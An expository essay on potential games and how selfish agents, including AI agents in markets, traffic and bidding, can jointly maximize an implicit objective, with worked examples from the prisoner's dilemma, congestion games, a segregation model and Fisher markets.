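# When Selfish AI Agents Collectively Optimize an Objective Nobody Chose

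## Games, equilibrium, and what it means for a group to pursue an objective

An implicit objective is a function that a group's joint behavior tends to raise or lower, although no agent in the group was given it as a goal. The idea comes from game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. It matters for AI because companies now run many AI agents side by side in advertising auctions, online shops and teams of language models. Each agent may pursue its own reward, and together they may bring about something that none of their makers specified.

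It is hard to know what even one agent is pursuing. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares designing a reward to writing a contract. Neither covers every case, so a designer can build an agent that clearly optimizes something and still not be sure what. Groups add a different difficulty, because even if every owner knew exactly what their agent was pursuing and approved of it, the outcome would still depend on how the agents' rewards interact.

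### Basic terms

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of agents (or players), a set of actions for each agent, and a payoff for each agent that depends on what all of them do. An agent can be a person, a firm or a program. A person's payoff is a number representing how much they like the outcome, while a learning program's payoff is the reward it is trained to increase. A joint action lists one action for every agent.

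A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by a unilateral deviation, which means changing its own action while all the others keep theirs. Let uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) be agent i's payoff when it plays aᵢ and the others play a₋ᵢ. The actions are an equilibrium if uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative action bᵢ. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Two agents may be in equilibrium even if both could do better by changing together, because the definition only considers one agent changing at a time.

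Some games have no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which each player chooses a definite action. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ, so whoever is losing would gain by turning their coin over. If the players may randomize, the game has an equilibrium in which each shows heads half the time. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium.

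Social welfare is the sum of all the agents' payoffs. Adding payoffs assumes that a unit counts the same for every agent, which is as much a moral judgment as a technical one, and economists sometimes combine payoffs in other ways.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate rooms and offers each a lighter sentence for confessing. A suspect cooperates with the other by staying silent and defects by confessing. Chris van Merwijk's forum post *Moloch games* (2020) uses the following payoffs, with player 1's number first in each cell.

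| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Player 1 defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Player 1 gains one unit by defecting in either case, and the same holds for player 2. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives both players 0, although each would get 1 if both cooperated.

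Each player pursues only its own payoff, but a single function, called a potential function, describes what both of them do. It assigns a number to each joint action, and when one agent alone changes its action, that number changes by the same amount as the agent's payoff. Van Merwijk builds the function by setting it to zero in one cell and working outward from there.

The potential at mutual defection can be set to 0. If player 2 switches to cooperation while player 1 keeps defecting, player 2's payoff drops from 0 to −1, so the potential in that cell is −1. By symmetry, the potential in the other mixed cell is also −1. Mutual cooperation can be reached from either mixed cell when the remaining defector switches to cooperation. That player's payoff drops from 2 to 1, so the potential falls from −1 to −2 by either route.

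The agreement between the two routes shows that the game has a potential. If they had given different numbers, no single function could have tracked both players' incentives. Matching pennies has no potential because its two routes disagree.

(The post prints −3 for mutual cooperation, which is a slip, since its own rule gives −2. The ranking of the cells survives the mistake, but a player who left mutual cooperation would then raise the function by 2 while gaining only 1.)

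| Joint action (player 1, player 2) | Payoffs | Potential | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 1, 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Cooperate, defect | −1, 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Defect, cooperate | 2, −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Defect, defect | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the players start at mutual cooperation and take turns improving their own payoffs. Player 1 defects and goes from 1 to 2, which raises the potential from −2 to −1 and lowers social welfare from 2 to 1. Player 2 then defects too and goes from −1 to 0. The potential reaches its maximum, welfare drops to 0, and neither player can improve any further. Each step raised the payoff of the player who took it, but both players prefer the outcome they started from. With these payoffs, the potential is social welfare with its sign reversed.

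Users of LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, call such traps "Moloch", after the god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. Their reference page *Moloch* gives the example of scientists who compete for grants. Each has to spend more hours on applications to keep up with the others, which leaves them all less time for science without increasing the total funding. A scientist who stops competing is replaced by one who continues. Even if they all promised to limit their time on applications, each would have a reason to break the promise.

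### Three objectives that are easy to confuse

The potential and social welfare move in exactly opposite directions here only because of the payoffs chosen. A commenter on *Moloch games* proposed raising the payoff for mutual defection to 5 each. The same construction then gives a potential of 0 for mutual defection, −6 for the mixed cells and −7 for mutual cooperation. The players still climb the potential to mutual defection, which is now the best outcome for both, with a social welfare of 10 against 2 for mutual cooperation.

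The commenter saw this as a flaw in the definition, arguing that a "Moloch" should leave everyone unhappy. Van Merwijk replied that the more basic question is what a group's behavior pushes toward, and that whether the result is good for the members comes after it. The commenter may have been right about the word, but van Merwijk had the better argument on the substance, because if implicit objectives are harmful by definition, we can't ask how often they do harm.

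The designer's objective is the function that those who built or govern the system want the group to serve, and it may differ from either of the other two. In the original story the designer is the prosecutor, who wants confessions. The number of confessions is 0, 1 or 2, which equals the potential plus 2, so the prisoners' selfish choices maximize the prosecutor's objective and leave both prisoners worse off than if neither had confessed. If two delivery robots face the same payoffs when choosing whether to yield or push ahead at a crossing, the operator presumably wants both to yield. In that case the designer's objective agrees with the robots' welfare and conflicts with the potential. The designer's objective therefore can't be inferred from the payoff table, which is the same in both cases.

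Social welfare includes only the payoffs of the agents in the game. Suppose the players are the pricing programs of two shops, and cooperation means that both keep prices high. Cooperation then raises the sum of their payoffs, but the customers, who are not in the payoff table, pay more. An authority that governs this market might well prefer that the programs defect.

Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit make a related distinction in *Aligned with whom?* (2022). Their direct alignment problem is whether an AI system accomplishes its operator's goals. Their social alignment problem concerns the system's effects on larger groups or on society, including externalities, which are costs and benefits that fall on outsiders. Both players in the prisoner's dilemma are directly aligned. Each does the best it can for its operator whatever the other does, yet both operators end up worse off than if both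 players had cooperated. Making either program better at its own job would only lead to mutual defection sooner. This fits Korinek and Balwit's proposed remedies, which are more robust engineering for direct alignment and governance for social alignment. By governance they mean enforcing existing norms on developers and operators and creating new norms for the AI systems themselves.

### Acting as if there were a goal

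If a game has a potential function, we can say that the group of players behaves as if it were optimizing something. Saying that the group has a goal is a much stronger claim, and it leads to different predictions.

Van Merwijk describes the players as acting collectively like a single Moloch that controls all of them at once. One reader objected that such a controller would never get stuck, since it could move every player straight to the best outcome. A small example supports the objection. Suppose two agents each choose between file formats A and B. They get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. The potential in these three cases is 2, 1 and 0. If both start on B, neither gains by switching alone, so they stay there. A single agent that controlled both choices and had the potential as its goal would switch both to A at once. The group changes one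 agent's choice at a time, so it stops at the first local maximum it reaches, even if a higher one exists.

Talk of a group's preferences needs the same care. Unilateral deviations compare only outcomes that differ in one agent's action, so the preferences they define are always incomplete, as van Merwijk observes. Saying that the pair "prefers" mutual defection to mutual cooperation means that the players can move from cooperation to defection through a series of unilateral changes, each of which benefits the player who makes it. Neither player chose between the two outcomes directly, and both would have chosen mutual cooperation if they could.

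Another commenter saw no benefit in treating Moloch as an agent, since it is only the result of agents who want different things. It does seem right that no such agent exists, but the mathematics doesn't require one. A ball that rolls into a valley lowers its potential energy without aiming to, and physicists can still use that energy to work out where the ball will stop. Evidence of a goal in the stronger sense would have to be behavior that the potential does not predict, such as two agents on format B who each accept a temporary loss to reach A together.

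### Whether a market has an objective

People who want to improve markets have disagreed over this kind of language. Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist who co-founded the AI Objectives Institute in 2021 and died in 2022, defended the institute's approach to a critic on LessWrong. He wrote that some bad market outcomes can be thought of as "missing components of the objective function" that markets systematically optimize. Pollution that no polluter pays for would be an example. He wanted an algorithmic way to decide whether and how to add the missing incentives, and did not argue for dismantling markets. He also warned that taxes, subsidies, regulations and product labels can backfire through Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once people aim at it. He considered such failures closely analogous to failures of AI safety.

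The critic was unconvinced, and replied that a market's "source code" has no place where anyone can set or change an objective function. In the critic's view, a market is a group of people who trade voluntarily, each in their own interest. Its bad outcomes come from game-theoretic dynamics that keep these people from reaching Pareto efficiency, where nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off.

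The prisoner's dilemma partly supports both Eckersley and the critic. The potential exists and accounts for every profitable move, even though neither player's code contains it, so the lack of a place to write an objective does not show that there is none. The critic's dynamics are also compatible with Eckersley's function in this game, since every step of those dynamics increases the function. Eckersley's missing component has an exact meaning here too. If each player is fined 2 units for defecting, the potential falls by 2 for every defector: mutual cooperation stays at −2, the mixed cells fall to −3, and mutual defection falls to −4. The fine is the missing component, and it moves the peak to mutual cooperation. The critic is still right that nobody edits the function directly, since a regulator changes it by changing the payoffs.

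All of this depends on the game having a potential function. Matching pennies has none, so there is no function that could be missing a component. Eckersley assumed that markets systematically optimize something, but his comment gave no argument that real markets are more like the prisoner's dilemma than matching pennies in having a potential. His framing remained in use after the exchange. *Aligning what?*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, lists the AI Objectives Institute among those who treat markets, cultures and institutions as things to align, and estimates the whole effort at the equivalent of five to ten full-time researchers.

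Some theorists hold that a group of agents often has an implicit objective that one can write down. Others hold that most groups have none, because the agents' incentives form cycles. Still others would choose the objective first and derive the agents' rewards from it. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) takes this last position, arguing that hand-set rewards are too brittle and proposing to use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to shape agents' incentives according to global objectives. Which view should guide practice depends on whether learning agents and language models behave as the theory predicts, whether an outside observer can recover and audit the objective, how far it departs from what the designers wanted, and whether anyone can change it once the system is running.

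## The case that selfish agents share a hidden objective

The strongest argument that selfish agents share an implicit objective comes from the theory of potential games, which the game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out in 1996. They gave an exact condition under which one function accounts for every selfish move by every agent. The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, and so do much larger games, including models of road traffic and urban housing. The function can also help predict which of several equilibria a group will settle into.

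### When one function tracks everyone's incentives

A function P of the joint action is an exact potential if, for every agent i, any two of its actions aᵢ and bᵢ, and any actions a₋ᵢ of the others,

uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = P(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − P(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

An ordinal potential only has to rise if and only if a unilateral deviation raises the deviating agent's payoff, and the two amounts may differ. Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, illustrates the difference with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 5, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. This game has an exact potential, but raising player 2's payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 2 eliminates it. Both players still gain by defecting whatever the other does, so the number of defectors is an ordinal potential.

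A game has an exact potential if and only if the payoff changes sum to zero around every four-step cycle of the following kind. Two agents each have two actions, and everyone else stays fixed. The first agent switches, then the second, then the first switches back, and then the second does too. Each step counts only the payoff change of the agent who moves. Yildiz's altered game fails this test because the changes, starting from mutual cooperation, are +1, +2, −1 and −1, which add up to 1. Matching pennies with a stake of 1 also fails, because the loser can gain 2 by turning a coin at every step, so the sum is 8.

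If the sum around a cycle is not zero, no potential exists, because P would need two different values in the same cell. If every four-move cycle sums to zero, the cell-by-cell construction used for the prisoner's dilemma works, because every route to a cell gives it the same value. Two routes to the same cell differ only in the order of the moves and in detours that cancel out. Swapping two consecutive moves by different agents doesn't change the total, because the old and new orders form the two halves of a four-move cycle.

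Rearranging the sum shows that the game has a potential only if each agent's switch changes the other's gain from switching by the same amount. (For actions that vary continuously, ∂²uᵢ/∂aᵢ∂aⱼ must equal ∂²uⱼ/∂aᵢ∂aⱼ.) Agents with sharply opposed interests can therefore still share a potential, provided that they influence each other's incentives equally. In matching pennies, the two amounts are equal in size but opposite in sign, so the game has no potential.

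Competing firms are a less obvious example. In the Cournot model, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Yildiz shows that this game has an exact potential only if demand is linear. But if all the firms have the same constant unit cost, multiplying all their outputs together and then by the profit margin per unit gives an ordinal potential for any demand curve. Suppose two firms produce q₁ and q₂ and the margin is 12 − q₁ − q₂. In equilibrium each produces 4 and earns 16, and the function equals 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If they formed a cartel and produced 3 each, both would earn 18, but the function would be only 3 × 3 × 6 = 54. Neither firm cares about this function, yet as long as both are producing, every profitable change by either one raises it. Customers are better off in equilibrium than under the cartel because the margin is 4 instead of 6.

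An exact potential is unique up to a constant. If P and R are both exact potentials of the same game, a unilateral deviation changes them by the same amount, so it leaves P − R unchanged. A series of unilateral deviations can connect any two joint actions, so P − R is the same for all of them. Ordinal potentials, however, can rank the same outcomes differently. In the earlier game of two agents choosing file formats, matching on A gives each agent a payoff of 2 and matching on B gives each a payoff of 1. One ordinal potential ranks A above B and another ranks B above A. Both are valid because no single deviation leads from one match to the other. Determining which of two equilibria ranks higher under the group's implicit objective therefore requires an exact potential, or some other reason to care about the size of the changes.

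With either kind of potential, selfish improvement must end if the number of joint actions is finite. Suppose that agents move one at a time and only when they gain. Every move raises P, so the agents never return to an earlier joint action. Since there are finitely many joint actions, the moves must eventually stop, and they can stop only where no agent can gain by moving, which is an equilibrium. No agent needs to know P or anyone else's payoff, and the order of moves doesn't matter.

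The guarantee does not cover simultaneous moves. If two agents start on different file formats and each switches to match the other at the same moment, their formats still differ, and they could keep swapping forever.

### Ten drivers and two roads

Robert Rosenthal found potentials for a large class of games in 1973, before the general definition existed. In a congestion game, agents choose among shared resources such as roads, and how well a resource serves each user depends only on how many agents use it. For a road, let c(k) be each agent's travel time when k agents use it. Rosenthal's potential assigns the road the sum c(1) + c(2) + … + c(k) and adds up these sums over all the roads.

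When a driver leaves a road with k users, that road's sum loses its last term, c(k), which was the driver's cost there. If the driver joins another road that already has j users, that road's sum gains c(j + 1), which is the driver's new cost. The potential therefore changes by the same amount as the driver's own cost. Selfish drivers switch only to lower their own cost, so each switch lowers the potential, and they stop when no single switch can lower it further.

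Suppose 10 drivers choose between two roads. The first always takes 10 minutes, and the second takes k minutes when k drivers use it. The first road contributes 10 to the potential for each of its 10 − k drivers, and the second contributes 1 + 2 + … + k, so the potential is 10(10 − k) + k(k + 1)/2. The total travel time, which is social welfare with its sign reversed, is 10(10 − k) + k², because each of the k drivers on the second road spends k minutes.

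| Drivers on the variable road (k) | Potential | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 65 | 75 |
| 8 | 56 | 84 |
| 9 | 55 | 91 |
| 10 | 55 | 100 |

The potential is lowest at k = 9 and k = 10. With 8 drivers on the variable road, a driver on the fixed road can switch and lower their cost from 10 to 9. With 9 there, the one driver left on the fixed road has a cost of 10 on either road, so both outcomes are equilibria. Total cost is lowest at k = 5, where five drivers have a cost of 5 and five have a cost of 10. At k = 10 every driver has a cost of 10, as they would if the variable road had never been built. Compared with k = 5, five drivers are worse off and nobody is better off.

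The potential differs from total delay because a driver who switches roads ignores the delay imposed on others. Moving from the fixed road to a variable road with k users changes the driver's own delay from 10 to k + 1, and the potential changes by the same amount, k − 9. The move also delays each of the k drivers already there by 1, so total delay changes by 2k − 9. Switching therefore increases total delay once k reaches 5, but it still benefits the driver until k reaches 9. Tolls could charge drivers for the delay they impose on others, but without tolls the drivers settle where the potential is lowest rather than where total delay is lowest.

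Every congestion game has a potential, and Yildiz also states the converse, that every finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to some congestion game. This includes games that don't involve traffic, such as the prisoner's dilemma.

A similar mismatch can arise in the rewards for AI drivers. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends potentials to games that unfold over many steps. Both vehicles in each pair receive the same reward, such as an equal penalty if they collide, and each vehicle's motion depends only on its own actions. The potential is then the expected discounted sum of the pair rewards, with each pair counted once. Social welfare counts each pair twice, once for each vehicle. If there are no other rewards, the potential is half of social welfare, so both rank outcomes the same way. But if each vehicle also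 gets a private reward for its own speed, both functions count that reward once, so the potential gives collisions only half as much weight relative to speed as social welfare does. A designer who writes a sensible reward for each vehicle could therefore get a fleet that takes more risks than the sum of those rewards would justify.

### A city that nobody wanted

Grauwin, Bertin and colleagues (2009), in *Competition between collective and individual dynamics*, found a starker case in a simplified version of Thomas Schelling's model of urban segregation. Their city has many blocks with the same number of flats, and half of all the flats are occupied. There is only one type of resident, so segregation here means that residents crowd into some blocks and leave others empty. They all want to live in a half-full block. If ρ is the share of a block's flats that are occupied, a resident's utility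 is

- u(ρ) = 2ρ, when ρ is at most 1/2;
- u(ρ) = m + 2(1 − m)(1 − ρ), when ρ is above 1/2.

The number m lies between 0 and 1. Both lines approach 1 as a block becomes half full. Utility is m in a full block and near 0 in an almost empty one, so residents dislike isolation more than crowding.

With half the city's flats occupied, everyone could have a utility of 1 if every block were half full. To find out where selfish moves lead instead, Grauwin and colleagues define a "link" function. For each block, it adds up the utility each resident would get on arrival if the block filled one resident at a time. For a large block, this total per flat is the area under the utility curve from 0 to ρ. This is Rosenthal's construction with blocks in place of roads and utility in place of cost. When a resident moves, the link changes by exactly the change in their own utility.

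For a half-full block, the area is a triangle with base 1/2 and height 1, so the link is 0.25. Filling the other half adds a strip of width 1/2 whose height slopes from 1 to m, so a full block has a link of 0.5 + m/4. If half the blocks are full and the rest are empty, the average link per block is 0.25 + m/8. This segregated city has a higher link than a city of half-full blocks whenever m is above 0, although its residents have an average utility of m instead of 1.

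In a second paper, *Effective Free Energy for Individual Dynamics*, Grauwin, Hunt and colleagues (2011) solve the case m = 1/2 and find that the link is highest when the occupied blocks have a density of √3/2, or about 0.87. Completely full blocks give the highest link only when m reaches 2/3.

| City with m = 1/2 | Link per block | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Every block half full | 0.250 | 1.00 |
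| Half the blocks full, half empty | 0.313 | 0.50 |
| 58% of blocks at density 0.87, the rest empty | 0.317 | 0.63 |

The mixed city is an equilibrium, since nobody can do better than 1, but it is fragile. With blocks of 100 flats and m = 1/2, a resident who makes a slightly bad move to another half-full block gets 0.99. The 49 people left behind drop to 0.98, so any of them would now gain by moving to a different half-full block. After a second resident leaves, a newcomer would get only 0.98 there, less than the 1 that residents of half-full blocks already have. Each departure makes the block worse for those who remain, so it empties, even though everyone prefers a half-full block.

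The researchers also let residents give some weight to a move's effects on everyone else, from 0 for pure selfishness to 1 for full concern with total utility. The mixed city returns once the weight reaches 1/(3 − 2m), which is one half when m = 1/2. They had expected it to need a weight of 1. Jensen (2019), in *The politics of physicists' social models*, reports the same group's finding that even a vanishingly small share of altruists can upset the segregated state. The link predicts well what identical selfish agents do, but a few agents of another kind may change the outcome.

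Jensen, a co-author of both earlier papers, doubts that the model explains much about real cities, where segregation has many causes and people don't have fixed utility functions. The model does show that one can't infer individual racism from a segregated city. Programs with a coded reward fit its assumptions better than people do, at least if the reward stays the same and the programs learn to pursue it. They would also need to affect each other equally, because in the general version of the model, a link exists only if each agent's arrival changes the other's utility by the same amount. The 2011 paper notes that identical agents meet this condition easily, but that examples with different kinds of agents are harder to construct.

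### Noisy choice and the favored equilibrium

The potential shows where selfish moves can stop, but a game may have many such places. Adding some randomness to the agents' choices narrows them down. In log-linear learning, a standard model of noisy choice, one randomly selected agent reconsiders its action at each step while the others keep theirs. It picks each available action with probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the action's payoff and β measures how strongly the agent responds to payoffs. At β = 0 it chooses uniformly at random, and at high β it nearly always takes the action with the highest payoff.

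In a potential game, the long-run probability of each joint action a is proportional to e^(βP(a)). We can check this by comparing two joint actions, a and b, that differ only in what agent i does. When i reconsiders, it is e^(β(uᵢ(b) − uᵢ(a))) times as likely to choose b as a, and because P is a potential, this ratio equals e^(β(P(b) − P(a))). If the group is also that many times as likely to be at b as at a, then moves from a to b happen exactly as often as moves from b to a. This condition, which physicists call detailed balance, holds for every such pair, so the probabilities don't change. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) points out that physicists study the same process as Glauber dynamics, with the potential in the role of energy.

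The file-format game, whose potential is highest when both agents use A, shows the effect. At β = 1 the pair spends about 61% of its time on A, 22% on B and the rest mismatched. At β = 5 it spends more than 99% on A. A pair that starts on B is no longer stuck there, because an occasional mistake can move it to A, and this happens more easily than a move from A to B.

However, a pair that starts on B can take a long time to reach A, about 300 steps on average at β = 5 and about 44,000 at β = 10, where mistakes are much rarer. As agents follow their own payoffs more reliably, their long-run behavior favors the maximum of the potential more strongly but takes longer to emerge.

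Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, proved the first limit on this waiting time that holds for potential games in general. The limit grows exponentially with the number of agents. Finding a near-maximum of an arbitrary potential is NP-complete, so no method can do it quickly in every case unless P equals NP. If the agents are interchangeable, as the ten drivers are, the limit grows only polynomially with their number. Maddux and colleagues also note that many learning rules reach some equilibrium of a potential game, but only log-linear learning is known to reach the maximum. They call the maximum the "efficient" equilibrium, but that name is accurate only when the potential and social welfare rise together, which they don't for the ten drivers.

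Noise also favors outcomes that many different joint actions can produce. For the drivers, k = 9 and k = 10 have the same potential, but there are ten ways to have nine drivers on the variable road (any of the ten can be the odd one out) and only one way to have all ten there. Noisy drivers are therefore ten times as likely to be at k = 9 as at k = 10. There are 45 ways to reach k = 8, and at β = 1 this more than makes up for its slightly worse potential. The drivers spend about 49% of their time at k = 8, against 29% at k = 9 and 3% at k = 10. The noise happens to lower their average total cost to about 86, compared with 91 or 100 in the two equilibria.

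Grauwin and colleagues include the same effect in their city by adding to the link a term for the number of possible arrangements, multiplied by the noise level. When the noise is strong enough, residents spread out evenly. If less than half of the flats are occupied, this is not the best arrangement for them, and the 2009 paper describes such a city as "homogeneous by noise, not by choice." Someone who saw only the evenly spread city could easily think the residents were optimizing an objective when the spread was due to randomness.

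An exact potential is a strict requirement, but some predictions still hold approximately when a game comes close to meeting it. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) proves that if a game is close to a potential game, the outcomes that survive as the noise vanishes come close to maximizing the nearby game's potential. The exact probabilities are less robust, because a small difference in payoffs can shift them a great deal when agents almost always choose their best action. Finding the nearest potential is a separate problem, which researchers were still working on in October 2026. Chen and Maheshwari (2026), in *Distributed Learning of α-Potential Functions in Strategic Multi-agent Systems*, look for the function with the smallest worst-case error when each agent knows only its own payoffs. In their numerical experiments, the method could improve on approximations from mathematical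 analysis alone.

### Reading the potential as what the group wants

*Moloch games* treats the potential as the utility function of the group's "Moloch", and so as an answer to what group dynamics "want". Van Merwijk suspected that game theorists had developed potential games mostly to make calculations easier, and so might have missed obvious questions about what these games imply for societies. The post also raises the question of whether one could split a society into several Molochs, so that the same person takes part in a "capitalism Moloch" and a "politics Moloch".

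One of the post's commenters sees no use in calling Moloch an agent. *Rooted Potential and Static Stability in Games* (Milchtaich, 2023) offers a way to describe a shared objective without treating it as an agent's. The potential difference between two joint actions is the sum of the gains that the movers make on the way from one to the other, which Milchtaich calls the "overall incentive to move". Saying that the two prisoners collectively want mutual defection then means that the moves leading there bring the movers a total gain of 2.

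Van Merwijk defends the idea in a reply about something else. Economists already have terms, such as externality and collective action problem, for groups that end up with outcomes none of their members like. Van Merwijk thinks talk of Moloch adds the habit of looking for a direction in which the whole system is optimizing. That does seem to add something, since calling the drivers' delay an externality explains why too many of them take the variable road, but predicting that nine or ten will take it requires the potential or an equivalent calculation.

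The commenter complained that a "Moloch", so defined, need not harm anyone. This is a real problem with potentials, and a more fundamental one than the commenter's altered prisoner's dilemma shows. Milchtaich gives two games with the same potential, in which player 1 chooses T or B and player 2 chooses L or R.

| Joint action | Payoffs in the first game | Payoffs in the second game | Potential of both games |
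|---|---|---|---|
| T, L | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 3 |
| T, R | −1, 0 | 0, −3 | 0 |
| B, L | 0, −1 | −3, 0 | 0 |
| B, R | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |

Both games have equilibria at (T, L) and (B, R), and noisy choice favors (T, L) with the same probabilities in both. That outcome is best for both players in the first game, but in the second both would prefer (B, R). An observer who knew only the potential could not tell which game the players were in.

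The reason is that each payoff in a potential game has two parts: uᵢ = P + dᵢ(a₋ᵢ). All agents share P, while dᵢ depends only on what the others do, so agent i can't change it and has no reason to consider it. In the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier section, dᵢ is the whole benefit of the other player's cooperation, 3 if they cooperate and 0 if they don't, and it has no effect on either player's choice.

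Guisasola and Saari (2020), in *With Potential Games, Which Outcome Is Better?*, separate the two parts for all games with two players and two actions each. In one of their examples, the equilibrium that maximizes the potential gives each player 5, and the other equilibrium gives each player 3. They then change only what each player's action does to the other, so that the first equilibrium gives each player 2 and the second gives 6. The potential stays the same, so noisy players still favor the first equilibrium, even though it now gives them a third of what the second would. Guisasola and Saari conclude that such conflicts are not rare enough to ignore, since adjusting these effects produces a whole family of them. The effects can also be arbitrarily large. An agent's action could do enormous damage to another agent without changing the potential, as long as the damage is the same whatever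 the other agent does.

The potential therefore doesn't measure harm, but this doesn't count against van Merwijk's claim about what groups do. The commenter accepted that "what society wants" is a useful notion and only wanted to reserve the name Moloch for cases where it conflicts with the members' good. Van Merwijk did not think the name very important. In a potential game, P shows what the group's behavior pushes toward, but working out whom that behavior hurts also requires the dᵢ terms, which don't affect the agents' choices.

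## Markets and automated bidding as optimization

In a potential game, the shared function follows from the agents' payoffs but often has no obvious meaning. In some markets, it does. In 1959 Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed that in one simple kind of market, when buyers each spend their own money as well as they can, the goods end up divided as if someone had maximized a measure of everyone's welfare, with each buyer weighted by budget. The software that manages advertisers' budgets can solve a closely related problem if the auctions use the right payment rule.

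### Fisher markets and the function behind them

A Fisher market, named after the economist Irving Fisher, has buyers with fixed budgets and one unit of each good, which the buyers can share in any proportion. Buyer i has a budget Bᵢ and values a unit of good j at vᵢⱼ, so their utility from the amounts xᵢⱼ is uᵢ = vᵢ₁xᵢ₁ + vᵢ₂xᵢ₂ + … . Unspent money is worth nothing to the buyers. In equilibrium, every buyer has the best bundle they can afford at the going prices, and the buyers together demand exactly one unit of each good.

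The Eisenberg-Gale program is the problem of choosing the amounts xᵢⱼ to maximize

B₁ log u₁ + B₂ log u₂ + … + Bₙ log uₙ

without handing out more than one unit of any good. This objective is budget-weighted Nash welfare. The logarithm makes each further gain in a buyer's utility count for less, so the maximum never leaves a buyer with nothing.

To see why the solution is a market equilibrium, let pⱼ be the rate at which the maximum would rise if there were slightly more of good j. Giving buyer i a little more of good j raises the objective at the rate Bᵢvᵢⱼ/uᵢ, since the derivative of log uᵢ is 1/uᵢ. At the maximum, this rate equals pⱼ for every buyer who gets some of good j and is no higher for anyone else. Otherwise, moving a little of the good from one buyer to another would raise the objective. Rearranging gives

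vᵢⱼ/pⱼ ≤ uᵢ/Bᵢ, with equality whenever buyer i gets some of good j.

If pⱼ is a price, the left side is the utility that buyer i gets per unit of money spent on good j, so buyers get only the goods that are the best value for money to them. They also spend their whole budgets, because buyer i's payment for each good, pⱼxᵢⱼ, equals Bᵢvᵢⱼxᵢⱼ/uᵢ, and these payments add up to Bᵢuᵢ/uᵢ = Bᵢ. Spending everything on the best-value goods is the best a buyer can do, so the prices and allocation form an equilibrium. Conversely, any equilibrium satisfies the same conditions, and because the objective is concave, any allocation that satisfies them maximizes it.

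Suppose there are two goods, A and B. Buyer 1 values them at 2 and 1, and buyer 2 values them at 1 and 2.

| Budgets (buyer 1, buyer 2) | Prices (A, B) | Buyer 1 gets | Buyer 2 gets | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 2, 2 | All of A | All of B | 2, 2 |
| 3, 1 | 8/3, 4/3 | All of A, 1/4 of B | 3/4 of B | 2.25, 1.5 |

With budgets of 3 and 1, buyer 1 buys both goods, so both must give it the same value for money, which means A costs twice as much as B. The buyers spend 4 in total, so the prices are 8/3 and 4/3. After paying 8/3 for A, buyer 1 has 1/3 left, which buys a quarter of B.

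The goods and the buyers' tastes are the same in both rows. Buyer 2 loses a quarter of B only because buyer 1 has more of the money. With equal budgets, giving each buyer their favorite good scores 2.77 on the objective, against 2.43 for the division in which buyer 2 loses that quarter. With budgets of 3 and 1, the first division still scores 2.77, but the second now scores 2.84, even though it lowers social welfare from 4 to 3.75. The objective weights each buyer by their budget, and nobody voted for those weights. If AI-run firms came to hold more of an economy's purchasing power, what they wanted to buy would likewise count for more.

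A change in the weights doesn't always affect who gets what. As long as neither buyer has more than twice the other's budget, each spends everything on their favorite good, and extra money only raises that good's price.

The allocation that maximizes budget-weighted Nash welfare doesn't depend on the scale used for each buyer's utility. Doubling all of buyer 2's values would make buyer 2 count twice as heavily in social welfare, but it would only add a constant, B₂ log 2, to budget-weighted Nash welfare, so the same allocation would still maximize it. We therefore don't have to compare one buyer's utility with another's, but only because the budgets determine how much each buyer counts.

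The result requires fixed budgets. In a general economy, where people's incomes depend on the prices of what they sell, total demand need not maximize any such function.

### Buyers who ignore their effect on prices

A market equilibrium is usually not a Nash equilibrium. *Asynchronous Proportional Response Dynamics* (Kolumbus, Levy and Nisan, 2023) studies a trading post where each buyer divides their budget into bids on the goods. The price of a good is the sum of the bids on it, and each bidder gets a share proportional to their bid.

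Suppose both buyers in the example have a budget of 2. In the market equilibrium, buyer 1 bids 2 on A and buyer 2 bids 2 on B. Since nobody else bids on A, buyer 1 could get all of it for a cent and bid the rest on B. Buyer 1 would then win almost half of B, which would raise buyer 1's utility from 2 to almost 2.5 and lower buyer 2's to about 1. The market equilibrium assumes that buyer 1 takes the price of A as given and so never considers this move.

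Budget-weighted Nash welfare is therefore not a potential for the buyers' actual payoffs. Kolumbus and colleagues found a way to get a potential by replacing those payoffs with artificial ones. If buyer i bids bᵢⱼ on good j, their "associated game" has the exact potential

Φ = Σᵢⱼ bᵢⱼ log vᵢⱼ + Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − log pⱼ).

The bids that maximize Φ are exactly the equilibrium bids of the original market.

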